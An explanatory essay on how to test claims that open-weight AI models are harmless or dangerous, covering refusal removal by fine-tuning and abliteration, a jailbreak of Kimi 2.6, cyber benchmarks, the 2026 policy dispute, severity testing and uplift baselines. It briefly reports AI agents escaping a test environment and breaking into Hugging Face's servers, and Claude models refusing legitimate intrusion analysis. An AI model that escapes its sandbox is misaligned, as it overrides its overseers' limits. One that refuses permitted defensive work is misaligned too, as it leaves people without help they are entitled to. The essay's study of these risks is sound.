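# How to test claims that open-weight AI models are harmless or dangerous

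## Open-weight models and the dispute over their danger

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a hosting company, and users can reach it only as a service. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, are open-weight. Developers, critics and governments disagree about whether people could use open-weight models to cause serious harm, especially through cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the summer of 2026, the disagreement became a public quarrel among the largest companies in the industry. Part of it is about values, such as how much risk to accept for cheap and widely shared technology. Much of it is about factual claims, which people can test by trying as hard as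 possible to produce the harm under controlled conditions, after agreeing on what would count as success or failure.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model converts the user's text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the billions of fixed numbers used in that arithmetic, and they hold whatever the model has learned. A developer sets them by having the model predict enormous quantities of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions.

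Downloading a model means copying the files that contain its weights, usually from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Anyone with the files and strong enough hardware can then run the model without further contact with its developer. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares an open-weight model to a helper that you take home and use as you like. With a closed model, by his comparison, the company controls how you interact with the helper.

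"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank, that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders can then change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. A developer may also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but enforcement is weak. Meta's licence prohibited military use, for example, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models.

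Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Developers use the same technique, called refusal training, to make their models decline harmful requests. They pair such requests with replies that decline them, then train the model on these pairs until it is likely to decline. This changes how the model responds to such requests but does not necessarily erase what it learned earlier about the subject.

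Anyone who holds the weights can undo a model's refusal training by fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies. A second method, abliteration, needs no new training and removes the internal pattern associated with refusing from the weights. Either method produces an uncensored model, a copy that no longer refuses requests. Such copies are common. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". According to the Centre for Future Generations, hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss appeared after its release in 2025. These figures are counts of uploads and don't show how many people use the copies, or for what.

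### Willingness and ability

People arguing about uncensored models often confuse whether a model answers harmful requests that another model would decline with whether its answers are accurate and complete enough to help someone cause harm. Removing a model's refusals makes it answer more of these requests but doesn't necessarily change how useful the answers are. An uncensored copy of a weak model will answer a question about pathogens confidently but wrongly, while a strong model that declines every such question may still contain most of what an expert would want to know.

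Many alarming demonstrations test only whether a model is willing to answer dangerous requests. Mindgard, a company that helps organizations defend their AI systems, spent a week on one such demonstration. It used prompts to get past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, and the model then produced what looked like instructions for explosives and chemical weapons. This is good evidence that the model's refusals were fragile. But CBS News's account mentions no check on whether the instructions would have worked, and without such a check, the demonstration does not show whether the model could provide working instructions.

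In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with two closed Claude models. According to Brookings, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated reverse-engineering an attack as an attack, so the staff used open-weight models instead. Counting these refusals would not have shown how well Claude can reverse-engineer software.

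A model's ability to cause harm needs to be measured separately from its refusals. In July 2026 the American and British government institutes for AI testing jointly ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The most serious outcome is getting the target to run code of the attacker's choosing. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any task, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. If that result is right, removing Kimi K3's refusals would not by itself have given an attacker this ability.

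The next model, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, did not offer the same reassurance. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged it strong at building complete attacks without human help. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, close to the 56 successes of Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders in the spring. The Anthropic team also made an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still performed most of its normal tasks, so one downloadable model combined willingness and ability. Different testers ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so the size of the jump between them is uncertain.

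Some official testers already report the two measurements separately. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave cyber capabilities and safeguards separate chapters in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI found that the model was about as good at cyber tasks as a leading closed model from five months earlier, and it reported separately which kinds of request the model's safeguards let through.

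Removing a model's refusals can also change its behavior on tasks where it would not have refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares ordinary and abliterated models (versions with refusals removed) from two families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, on a betting task unrelated to harm. The ordinary models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect. The abliterated Gemma models bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and the Qwen models 7.4 points more often. Expressed confidence fell in one family and rose in the other. The models became neither better nor worse at the task, which fits the view that ability can survive the removal of refusals. But an uncensored model still behaves somewhat differently from its parent, so a tester who wants to know what it can do should test it directly.

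An attacker with good technical material can use fine-tuning to make a model better at a harmful task as well as more likely to attempt it. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model can provide less of it once its refusals are removed.

### What release changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outsiders soon found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked websites to remove the old files, but it could not have changed or deleted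 the copies already on other people's machines.

Developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Anthropic discovered that some users had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it closed and reported their accounts. It could do so because every request to Claude passes through systems the company oversees. Nobody holds comparable records for a model that runs on a private computer, so past experience with open-weight models is hard to use as evidence. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety. The lack of records is also a reason not to assume that hidden misuse is widespread. Harm is well documented in one field, however. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual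 abuse.

For testers, the largest difference between open-weight and closed models is that attackers can change an open-weight model after the test. When an institute tests a closed model together with its filters, it examines roughly what an attacker will face. With an open-weight model, the attacker can delete the filters, which are separate programs, and then fine-tune the model. CAISI cautions, alongside its measurements of GLM-5.2's resistance to hostile prompts, that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* concludes that sending a model questions and grading its answers misses the risks that come from modification. Auditors need to obtain the weights and build the altered versions that an attacker would build.

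Developers also need to test a model before publishing its weights, because a bad result afterwards comes too late to prevent copying. For example, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### The letter of July 2026 and the reply

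The dispute began with Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Officials in the Trump administration began to consider measures against Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July 2026 a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X. The number soon passed 70 and was above 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, stayed out at first but later signed.

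Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. Its best safety argument is that attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so the people who protect hospitals, banks and software projects need models of comparable strength that they can inspect and adapt without a supplier's permission. Hugging Face's trouble with the Claude models, which had become public that same month, illustrates this argument very well. The signatories add that closed models can also fail or suffer break-ins in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that dependence on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace.

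Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a post on the company's website. He denied ever having sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objects to the assumption that wide access must favour defenders. His counterexample is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. If so, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker more, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. He therefore wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

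Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield his company from competition but said that this had never been his goal. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips on which open-weight models run. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow. Self-interest has no bearing on who is right, but it is a reason to want better evidence from everyone.

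Many researchers who work on the problem take neither side. Casper and colleagues, who include staff of Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, credit open-weight models with making independent safety research possible on systems near the frontier, but they also describe risks that have no reliable remedy. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On those figures, a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model could appear in a downloadable one within a year.

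Each side says it wants evidence. The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei writes that rigorous testing before release should answer the question. The tests so far have persuaded few people, partly because of who ran them. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before publishing it and concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available, a judgement about marginal risk. The Centre for Future Generations objected that the company had judged itself by its own standard. Anthropic also tested a model and found it alarming, but the model belonged to a competitor.

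The results also bear on the disputed question less often than they appear to. A signatory of the letter can accept every figure in the GLM-5.3 study and still hold that defenders gain more from the model than attackers do; Fasano and colleagues grant that defenders benefit. Amodei can accept that Kimi K3 never got a target to run an attacker's code on ExploitBench, because he worries about models that can. Evidence cannot test the position of a supporter of open weights who dismisses every laboratory demonstration as unrealistic, or of a critic who answers every failed attack by saying that a better attacker would have succeeded. Testing either position requires an experiment that its holder agrees in advance could change their mind.

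## Stating a claim that a test can refute

As people usually state them, the claim "this model is dangerous" can't be refuted by any experiment, and the claim "this model is harmless" can't be proved by one. The philosopher Karl Popper explained why some claims can't be refuted and others can't be proved. To make the dispute testable, the two sides need to agree on who the attacker is, what budget the attacker has and how much help counts as harmful.

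### The asymmetry between the claims

One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. It is reversed for claims that something exists, which one example can prove but a failure to find one doesn't refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. In a passage that a reader copied into Pelle's forum thread *Karl Popper* (2019), Popper imagines the claim that some series of Latin verses, recited in the right manner at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. He thought this false, but no observation could refute it, since a believer can always suppose that nobody has tried the right verses yet.

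The loose danger claim is that some method gets harmful help from this model, which has the same form as the claim about the verses. One working example proves it, but a hundred failed attempts do not refute it, because the next prompt or round of fine-tuning might succeed. The loose harmlessness claim is the negation, that no method gets harmful help from the model, so one working example refutes it and no number of failed attempts proves it. A critic can therefore always say that the testers have not found the method yet, and a supporter cannot prove that no method exists.

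Popper accepted that one conflicting observation is never enough in practice to refute a claim, because it may be a measurement error. So a single success should not settle the matter if other testers cannot reproduce it.

Popper also distinguished claims about an unlimited class from claims about a limited one. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (Nielsen, 2015) illustrates this with stones. "All thrown stones follow parabolas" covers every throw that anyone will ever make, while "all the throws measured so far followed parabolas" covers a list that someone could check. Specifying the attacker and their resources limits claims about AI models in a similar way. The dispute is then about whether people of a certain kind, with a certain amount of money and time, would find a method, rather than whether one exists somewhere. There are still too many such people to test them all, but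 testers can recruit a sample, give them the model and count how many succeed. The claim that such people would find a method and the claim that they wouldn't now predict different counts, so the test can refute either one, with a risk of sampling error that testers can calculate beforehand.

### Severity

A claim that could have failed a test gains little from passing if the test was too easy. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has made this idea precise under the name of severity. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for counting data as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test the claim has passed:

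severity = P(a result less favourable to the claim, if the claim is false)

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same rule to software that makes predictions about people. Its test is designed so that it would probably detect an algorithm that predicts something other than what its users intend.

A dangerous model can pass a refusal test. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to an unmodified open-weight model and calls it harmless if it declines at least 190. Suppose the model is dangerous, because it has the relevant knowledge and anyone can remove its refusals, but as published it declines 98 per cent of such requests. It will pass more than 99 times in 100. The severity of the test for the claim "this model is harmless" is therefore below 1 per cent, so passing is almost no evidence for that claim.

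The same 200 requests are a good test of a different claim, that the unmodified model declines at least 85 per cent of such requests. A model that declined fewer would pass less than once in 10,000 tests. Mayo writes in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) that it is incorrect to speak of the severity of a test in itself, since severity always concerns a particular claim. This matters in practice when developers report results only for models with safeguards in place. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, that such reports make the models look less dangerous than they might be once someone gets past the safeguards.

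Critics can make the opposite mistake. Mindgard's demonstration was a severe test of the claim that Kimi 2.6's refusals were fragile, but a weak test of the claim that the model could help someone build a weapon.

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers reject Mayo's standard. They hold that once the data are in, the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under each of two rival hypotheses. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo objects that this ignores how researchers selected the result. If a tester measures 20 independent tasks on which a model makes no difference, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reporting only the task that gave the false alarm would be misleading. Her opponents can guard against this by starting from a strong presumption that there is no effect. But the two sides in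 a dispute over open weights disagree about the starting presumption, so they will probably find it easier to agree on error rates.

### From slogan to protocol

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of an invented model, M-2. A supporter says that it is harmless, and a critic says that it is a cyberweapon. To get a test out of this, they first need a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what skill, money and time they have. They also need a baseline, meaning what the attacker would use if M-2 did not exist. They might settle on these terms:

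- Model: the exact files that the developer plans to publish, plus an uncensored copy prepared by specialists, since real attackers could soon download one.
- Actor: one person with a computer science degree and no professional experience in security.
- Resources: $10,000 of rented computing and four weeks of full-time work.
- Task: gain full control of a copy of a small company's network, which the testers run on isolated machines.
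- Baseline: the same kind of person with the same money and time, web search and the best open-weight model already available.
- Smallest uplift that matters: 15 percentage points.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, measured here by the share who succeed. Measuring it requires a baseline group that works without the model. A 2023 hackathon on pandemic influenza had no such group, so its results could not show how much the model added to what participants could have found without it.

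The harmlessness claim is now that M-2 raises such people's success rate on this task by less than 15 percentage points over the baseline. The danger claim is that M-2 raises it by 15 points or more, so exactly one of the two claims is true.

Suppose the supporter had instead defended "no uplift" and the critic "50 points of uplift", and the result was 20 points. The result is closer to the supporter's figure, but both claims are wrong. Mayo uses the term "fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism" for treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis merely because they fit some chosen rival much worse. A pair of claims that leaves no gap between them avoids this fallacy.

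The two sides also have to agree on what they will accept as a fact. "Full control" could mean many things, so they might define it as reading a random code the testers have hidden on the company's main server, with a referee to rule on doubtful cases. Popper compared this step to a jury's verdict. The jury agrees on what happened by following fixed rules, and a later court can overturn the verdict if new evidence appears.

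They then write down what each side would concede, depending on the result. Because the experiment uses a sample, it yields a range of plausible uplifts. The table shows what each side might agree to for three possible ranges, using the conventional 95 per cent confidence level.

| Plausible range of uplift | The supporter's position | The critic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 points | The harmlessness claim passed | Concedes that M-2 does not give this actor 15 points of uplift on this task |
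| 19 to 37 points | Concedes that M-2 gives this actor at least 15 points of uplift on this task | The danger claim passed |
| 8 to 24 points | Concedes that the test did not show M-2 to be harmless | Concedes that the test did not show M-2 to be dangerous |

Both sides sign the document and deposit it with a third party before anyone sees a result. Researchers call this pre-registration. Popper similarly wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", and Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, makes the point more briefly with "No thresholds, no tests, no falsification". Some journals already publish Registered Reports, a format in which, as *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) describes it, researchers commit before collecting data to the outcomes that would confirm their hypothesis and those that would count against it. McCaslin and colleagues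 want developers' reports on dangerous capabilities to include such conditions and disclose whether anyone pre-registered them.

Two recent AI papers state which results would count against their claims. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how far the models in academic studies trail the best available ones, and how often the studies' abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. Its plan stated in advance that if fewer than 5 per cent of abstracts did so, this would count against the paper's thesis. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that work over several sessions, has a rule that if one of its checks fails, the result is still reported but the corresponding claim must be dropped or narrowed. One check required that a baseline system solve at most half the tasks, so that better systems had room to show an improvement. The baseline solved only 21 of 180 tasks overall, but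 it solved all 12 in one category and all 6 in another, and the paper reports that the check failed in both categories.

The losing side concedes only the claim about M-2 in the document. A critic can still suspect that M-2 would help a skilled criminal, and a supporter can still think that M-2 helps defenders more than attackers. Some of these other claims need different tests.

### Excuses to settle in advance

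The side that a test goes against rarely concedes at once. A critic can say that a better attacker would have succeeded, and a supporter can say that the demonstration was unrealistic. Both replies are possible because no experiment tests a claim on its own. Let D be the danger claim and E the assumption that participants used M-2 as well as real attackers would. Together, D and E predict a high success rate. If the rate is low, at least one of them is false, and the critic can keep D by giving up E. If the rate is high, a supporter can reject the assumption that the copied network resembles a real one. Jo and Wilson (2025) show in *Position* that even treating a test score as evidence of a model's capability presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means.

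Some excuses for a failed prediction are true, so it would be a mistake to reject them all. Getting a model to perform at its best, known as elicitation, is hard, and McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of developers' reports often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the testers'. Popper's rule was to accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. "Somebody better would have succeeded" fails this rule because it makes the danger claim harder to test. An acceptable assumption would name a technique the actor could afford and predict, for example, that it would raise the success rate by 20 points, because someone could then try the technique.

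The two sides can therefore list in the protocol which objections to a result they will accept, how to check each one, and what happens if it holds. To check for weak elicitation, they could give a few extra participants a model that testers already know can do the task. If most of these participants also fail, the setup could not have detected a dangerous model, and the critic may set the result aside. If they succeed, the critic has 60 days to name a specific technique within the actor's budget, and the testers try it on a fresh sample. The critic may not object that an expert would have done better, because the protocol concerns beginners.

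To address the objection that the test is artificial, the supporter has to list, before the test, whatever a real company has that the copy lacks, such as staff who watch for intruders. The testers then either add each missing item or get the supporter's written agreement that the result will stand without it. A supporter who raises a new difference afterwards is making a new claim, and the old result stands until someone tests that claim. The protocol should also list faults that would void the test for both sides, such as members of the baseline group gaining access to M-2.

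Rubin (2025) objects that pre-registration doesn't make severity easier to judge if researchers may depart from their plans, because each departure raises the chance of a false positive by an unknown amount. This is a good argument against unplanned changes, but a weaker one against exceptions written into the plan, since testers can include those when they calculate the error rate. Testers can at least publish a list of unplanned changes, as *Frontier Lag* did when it left out two planned variables, so that readers can treat the affected results as provisional.

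### Claims about future models

The protocol for M-2 tests one set of files. Passing it doesn't entitle a supporter to conclude that open-weight models are harmless, or a critic to conclude that they are dangerous, because either conclusion would also cover models that nobody has trained yet. For example, Kimi K3 never got a target to run an attacker's code on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 later showed that this was not true of open-weight models in general.

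Anyone who extrapolates from current models to future ones relies on a further assumption and should state it. A critic who argues from current closed models to future open ones assumes that open models will stay only a few months behind and that developers will keep publishing the weights. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 shows that the second assumption can fail. A supporter who expects future models to be harmless might assume that developers will filter hazardous material out of the training data, or that defences will improve at least as fast as attacks. Either side can turn its assumption into a dated forecast, for example that some downloadable model will exceed 15 points of uplift in the M-2 protocol by the end of 2027. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers' reports include predictions of near-term performance.

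Results for M-2 itself also go out of date, even though its files stay the same, because attackers may later combine the model with better tools or fine-tune it more cheaply. The claim should therefore cover only the techniques available at the time of the test, and anyone who relies on it two years later should repeat the test with newer techniques.

### The burden of proof

When the result is undecided, as in the last row of the table, somebody still has to decide whether to publish the weights, and the decision goes against whichever side has the burden of proof. Many who want caution place that burden on the developer, because nobody can recall the weights after release, whereas a developer who waits can still publish later. Many supporters of open weights place it on whoever wants to restrict release, because defenders and independent researchers lose time they can't recover while they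 go without the model.

Both arguments are sound within limits. Irreversibility is a strong reason to delay release for a test that takes a few weeks, but a much weaker reason to hold a model back indefinitely after it has passed. Critics should not demand proof that no method of misuse exists, because a developer can't provide it, though it can put a bounded claim through a severe test. Nor should critics have to wait for a real attack, since the experiment is meant to find the danger before one happens.

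How sure the decision-maker needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let H be the net loss from publishing a dangerous model, B the net loss from withholding a harmless one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Publishing has the lower expected cost when

p × H < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (B + H).

If publishing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the developer should publish only if the probability of danger is below 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50 per cent. The experiment alone does not supply that probability, because severity measures how well testers have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. If false reassurance is the worse mistake, the two sides can also design the test to require stronger evidence for accepting the harmlessness claim than for accepting the danger claim.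 The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of such tests in the 1930s, left the investigator to decide how to balance the two mistakes.

Testers can calculate the smallest uplift that matters in a similar way. Suppose that 200 people like the one in the protocol attempt such an attack every year, that each success costs its victims $5 million, and that publishing M-2 is worth $150 million a year to everyone else. Each percentage point of uplift adds two successful attacks and $10 million of damage a year, so the harm equals the benefit at 15 points. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. A critic who values publication at $50 million a year would set the threshold at 5 points, and a supporter who values it at $500 million would set it at 50. They can pre-register both thresholds and run one experiment. If the plausible range is 19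 to 37 points, the critic will oppose publication and the supporter will favour it, although they agree about what M-2 can do.

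## Choosing what to compare the model with

Every participant in the 2023 hackathon on pandemic influenza had a model to help. The hackathon started an argument about baselines that still applies to tests of open-weight models.

### A hackathon with no web-only group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* how they gave 17 people around Boston one to three hours to work out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants ranged from complete beginners in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology, and they had to make their pretended intentions obvious in their prompts. They questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's chat version, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", was an uncensored version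 that the team had trained further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web.

The ordinary version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the uncensored one nearly always tried to answer. The team marked the chat logs against a private checklist of what an attacker would need to know. No participant collected enough, though one came very close, and several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Participants lost a lot of time to invented facts and references. Whenever they missed an item, the researchers questioned the uncensored model themselves, and it could supply the answer. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already knew what to ask and could recognize a wrong reply.

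The blogger 1a3orn objected in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that nobody in the experiment had used web search alone. The researchers had compiled their checklist from online sources and scientific papers, so experts could evidently find the information without a model. The experiment did not show how much of it a beginner could have found in the same few hours.

1a3orn sets two conditions for evidence that a model contributes to biological weapons. The model must provide something people cannot easily get elsewhere, and lacking it must be a serious obstacle to building a weapon. If laboratory work and access to materials make up 99.9 per cent of the difficulty, even a perfect tutor removes only the remaining 0.1 per cent. Comparing people who use the model with people who have only the web tests the first condition but not the second, since both groups might write excellent plans that neither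 could carry out.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that even if the information is available elsewhere, models make it quicker to find and understand, and people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. 1a3orn replied by rewriting their passage with Google search in place of language models. The argument read just as well, and few people would ban search engines because of it. This is a fair objection to the policy conclusion, but an experiment can measure ease of use. If beginners get further in three hours with a model than with a search engine, the model has helped them, even if every fact was online.

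One of the paper's authors accepted part of the criticism in a public reply. The author wrote that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without one, the study did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. The team had considered including such a group but decided against it. The author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a language model is useful because it can explain things as an expert would, at low cost, and not only because it can supply facts.

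One of the authors' colleagues at SecureBio, the biosecurity organization where most of them worked, thought the paper shifted between two claims. The first was that publishing weights lets other people remove a model's safeguards, which the contrast between the two Llama models supports well. The second was that current models, once uncensored, already help people get the knowledge needed to cause a pandemic. Testing the second claim requires a comparison group without a model. The colleague guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of this at 17 per cent. In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee wrote that even the authors seemed confused about whether they were trying to show that current models increase the risk.

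### RAND's internet-only teams

RAND, an American research institute, ran a study with the missing group in the same year (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve teams of three each had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to plan a biological attack on paper. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team per scenario had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two language models, labelled LLM A and LLM B in the report. The researchers assigned the teams at random.

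Four specialists in biology and four in security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for feasibility in their own field. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two results:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score is appropriate because an attack fails if either the biology or the operations fails.

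The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 points, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no plan was close to workable. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the abilities of the models of summer 2023.

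The study had so few teams that it could detect only a difference of about 1 point or more. The published scores imply a 95 per cent range from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the result is good evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a moderate one. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating the findings as conclusive.

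The teams also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the models, and a baseline of four teams is too small to even out differences in effort and skill. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and the researchers suspected that it had underperformed. The model teams beat it by an average of 0.81 points. Without that scenario, the model teams would have trailed the internet-only teams by about 0.6 points overall instead of 0.22. An extra team of people skilled at getting round safeguards had the highest score, 5.24, although fewer specialists assessed its plan. The researchers attributed its success mostly to diligent reading of the scientific literature.

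The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about open weights, because both models had safeguards and Mouton and colleagues examined no fine-tuned or unguarded ones. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Refusals probably don't fully explain the results, since LLM B was more forthcoming and its teams scored lowest. But the study compared internet access alone with internet access plus a model that often declined to help, and an attacker with an uncensored copy would not face those refusals.

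A test of an open-weight model needs both an uncensored version of the model and a baseline, but Gopal and colleagues had no baseline and RAND had no uncensored model. Adding a group that uses the ordinary version, with its refusals intact, can show how much of any uplift comes from removing them. Comparing these groups doesn't show whether people could carry out the plans they write, which a laboratory trial examined in 2026.

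### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for a baseline into a general six-step framework. The framework assesses the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk these models add to what already exists. Absolute risk is the total risk at a model's level of capability, whatever else is available. The six steps would work as follows for M-2, the invented model whose critic calls it a cyberweapon.

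1. Identify the threat. Name the attackers, their resources and the way they would carry out the attack. The M-2 protocol does this with its beginner, the $10,000 and the copied company network.
2. Describe the existing risk. Find out how often people like this already break into small companies, and with what tools.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and staff who watch for intruders, as well as the law.
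4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. This is where the experiment comes in, with its comparison between people who have M-2 and people who don't.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They might use M-2 themselves to find and repair the flaws that it helps attackers to exploit.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that small companies will actually install the repairs.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The hackathon paper lacked four steps: the existing risk, evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defence, and a statement of uncertainties. They add that an incomplete analysis cannot by itself establish a marginal risk, though it isn't necessarily flawed.

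The framework sometimes counts against open models. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images made without the subject's consent, they found a considerable marginal risk, because fine-tuned image generators let people without special skills produce pictures of a particular person and defences are hard to devise. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws. That judgement dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep better access to such tools and that stronger models won't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3's results at building attacks are a good reason to recheck both assumptions.

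Kapoor and colleagues say their procedure can't determine whether a model should be published. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it covers only the kinds of misuse people have already thought of. They also allow for several baselines, including a closed release of the same model, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result.

### Five baselines and the claims they test

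Suppose 40 per cent of beginners with web search and an uncensored copy of M-2 take over the test network. The table compares this figure with five invented baselines. In each case, the smallest uplift that matters is still 15 percentage points.

| What the comparison group has | Success rate | Uplift from M-2 | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 12% | 28 points | M-2 helps more than searching does |
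| Web search and a two-year-old open model | 20% | 20 points | Open models have become more dangerous since then |
| Web search and a closed model with its safeguards on | 27% | 13 points | An open M-2 gives attackers more than existing services do |
| Web search and the best current open model | 31% | 9 points | Publishing M-2 adds to what anyone can already download |
| Web search and a human expert | 65% | −25 points | M-2 can replace an expert |

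A critic could truthfully report an uplift of 28 points, and a supporter an uplift of 9, about the same model and the same 40 per cent result.

Web search is the right baseline for testing whether AI helps this kind of attacker at all. Search without AI has become harder to isolate because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Testers can block these answers to measure the effect of AI as a whole, or leave them in to better reflect what a real attacker without M-2 would have.

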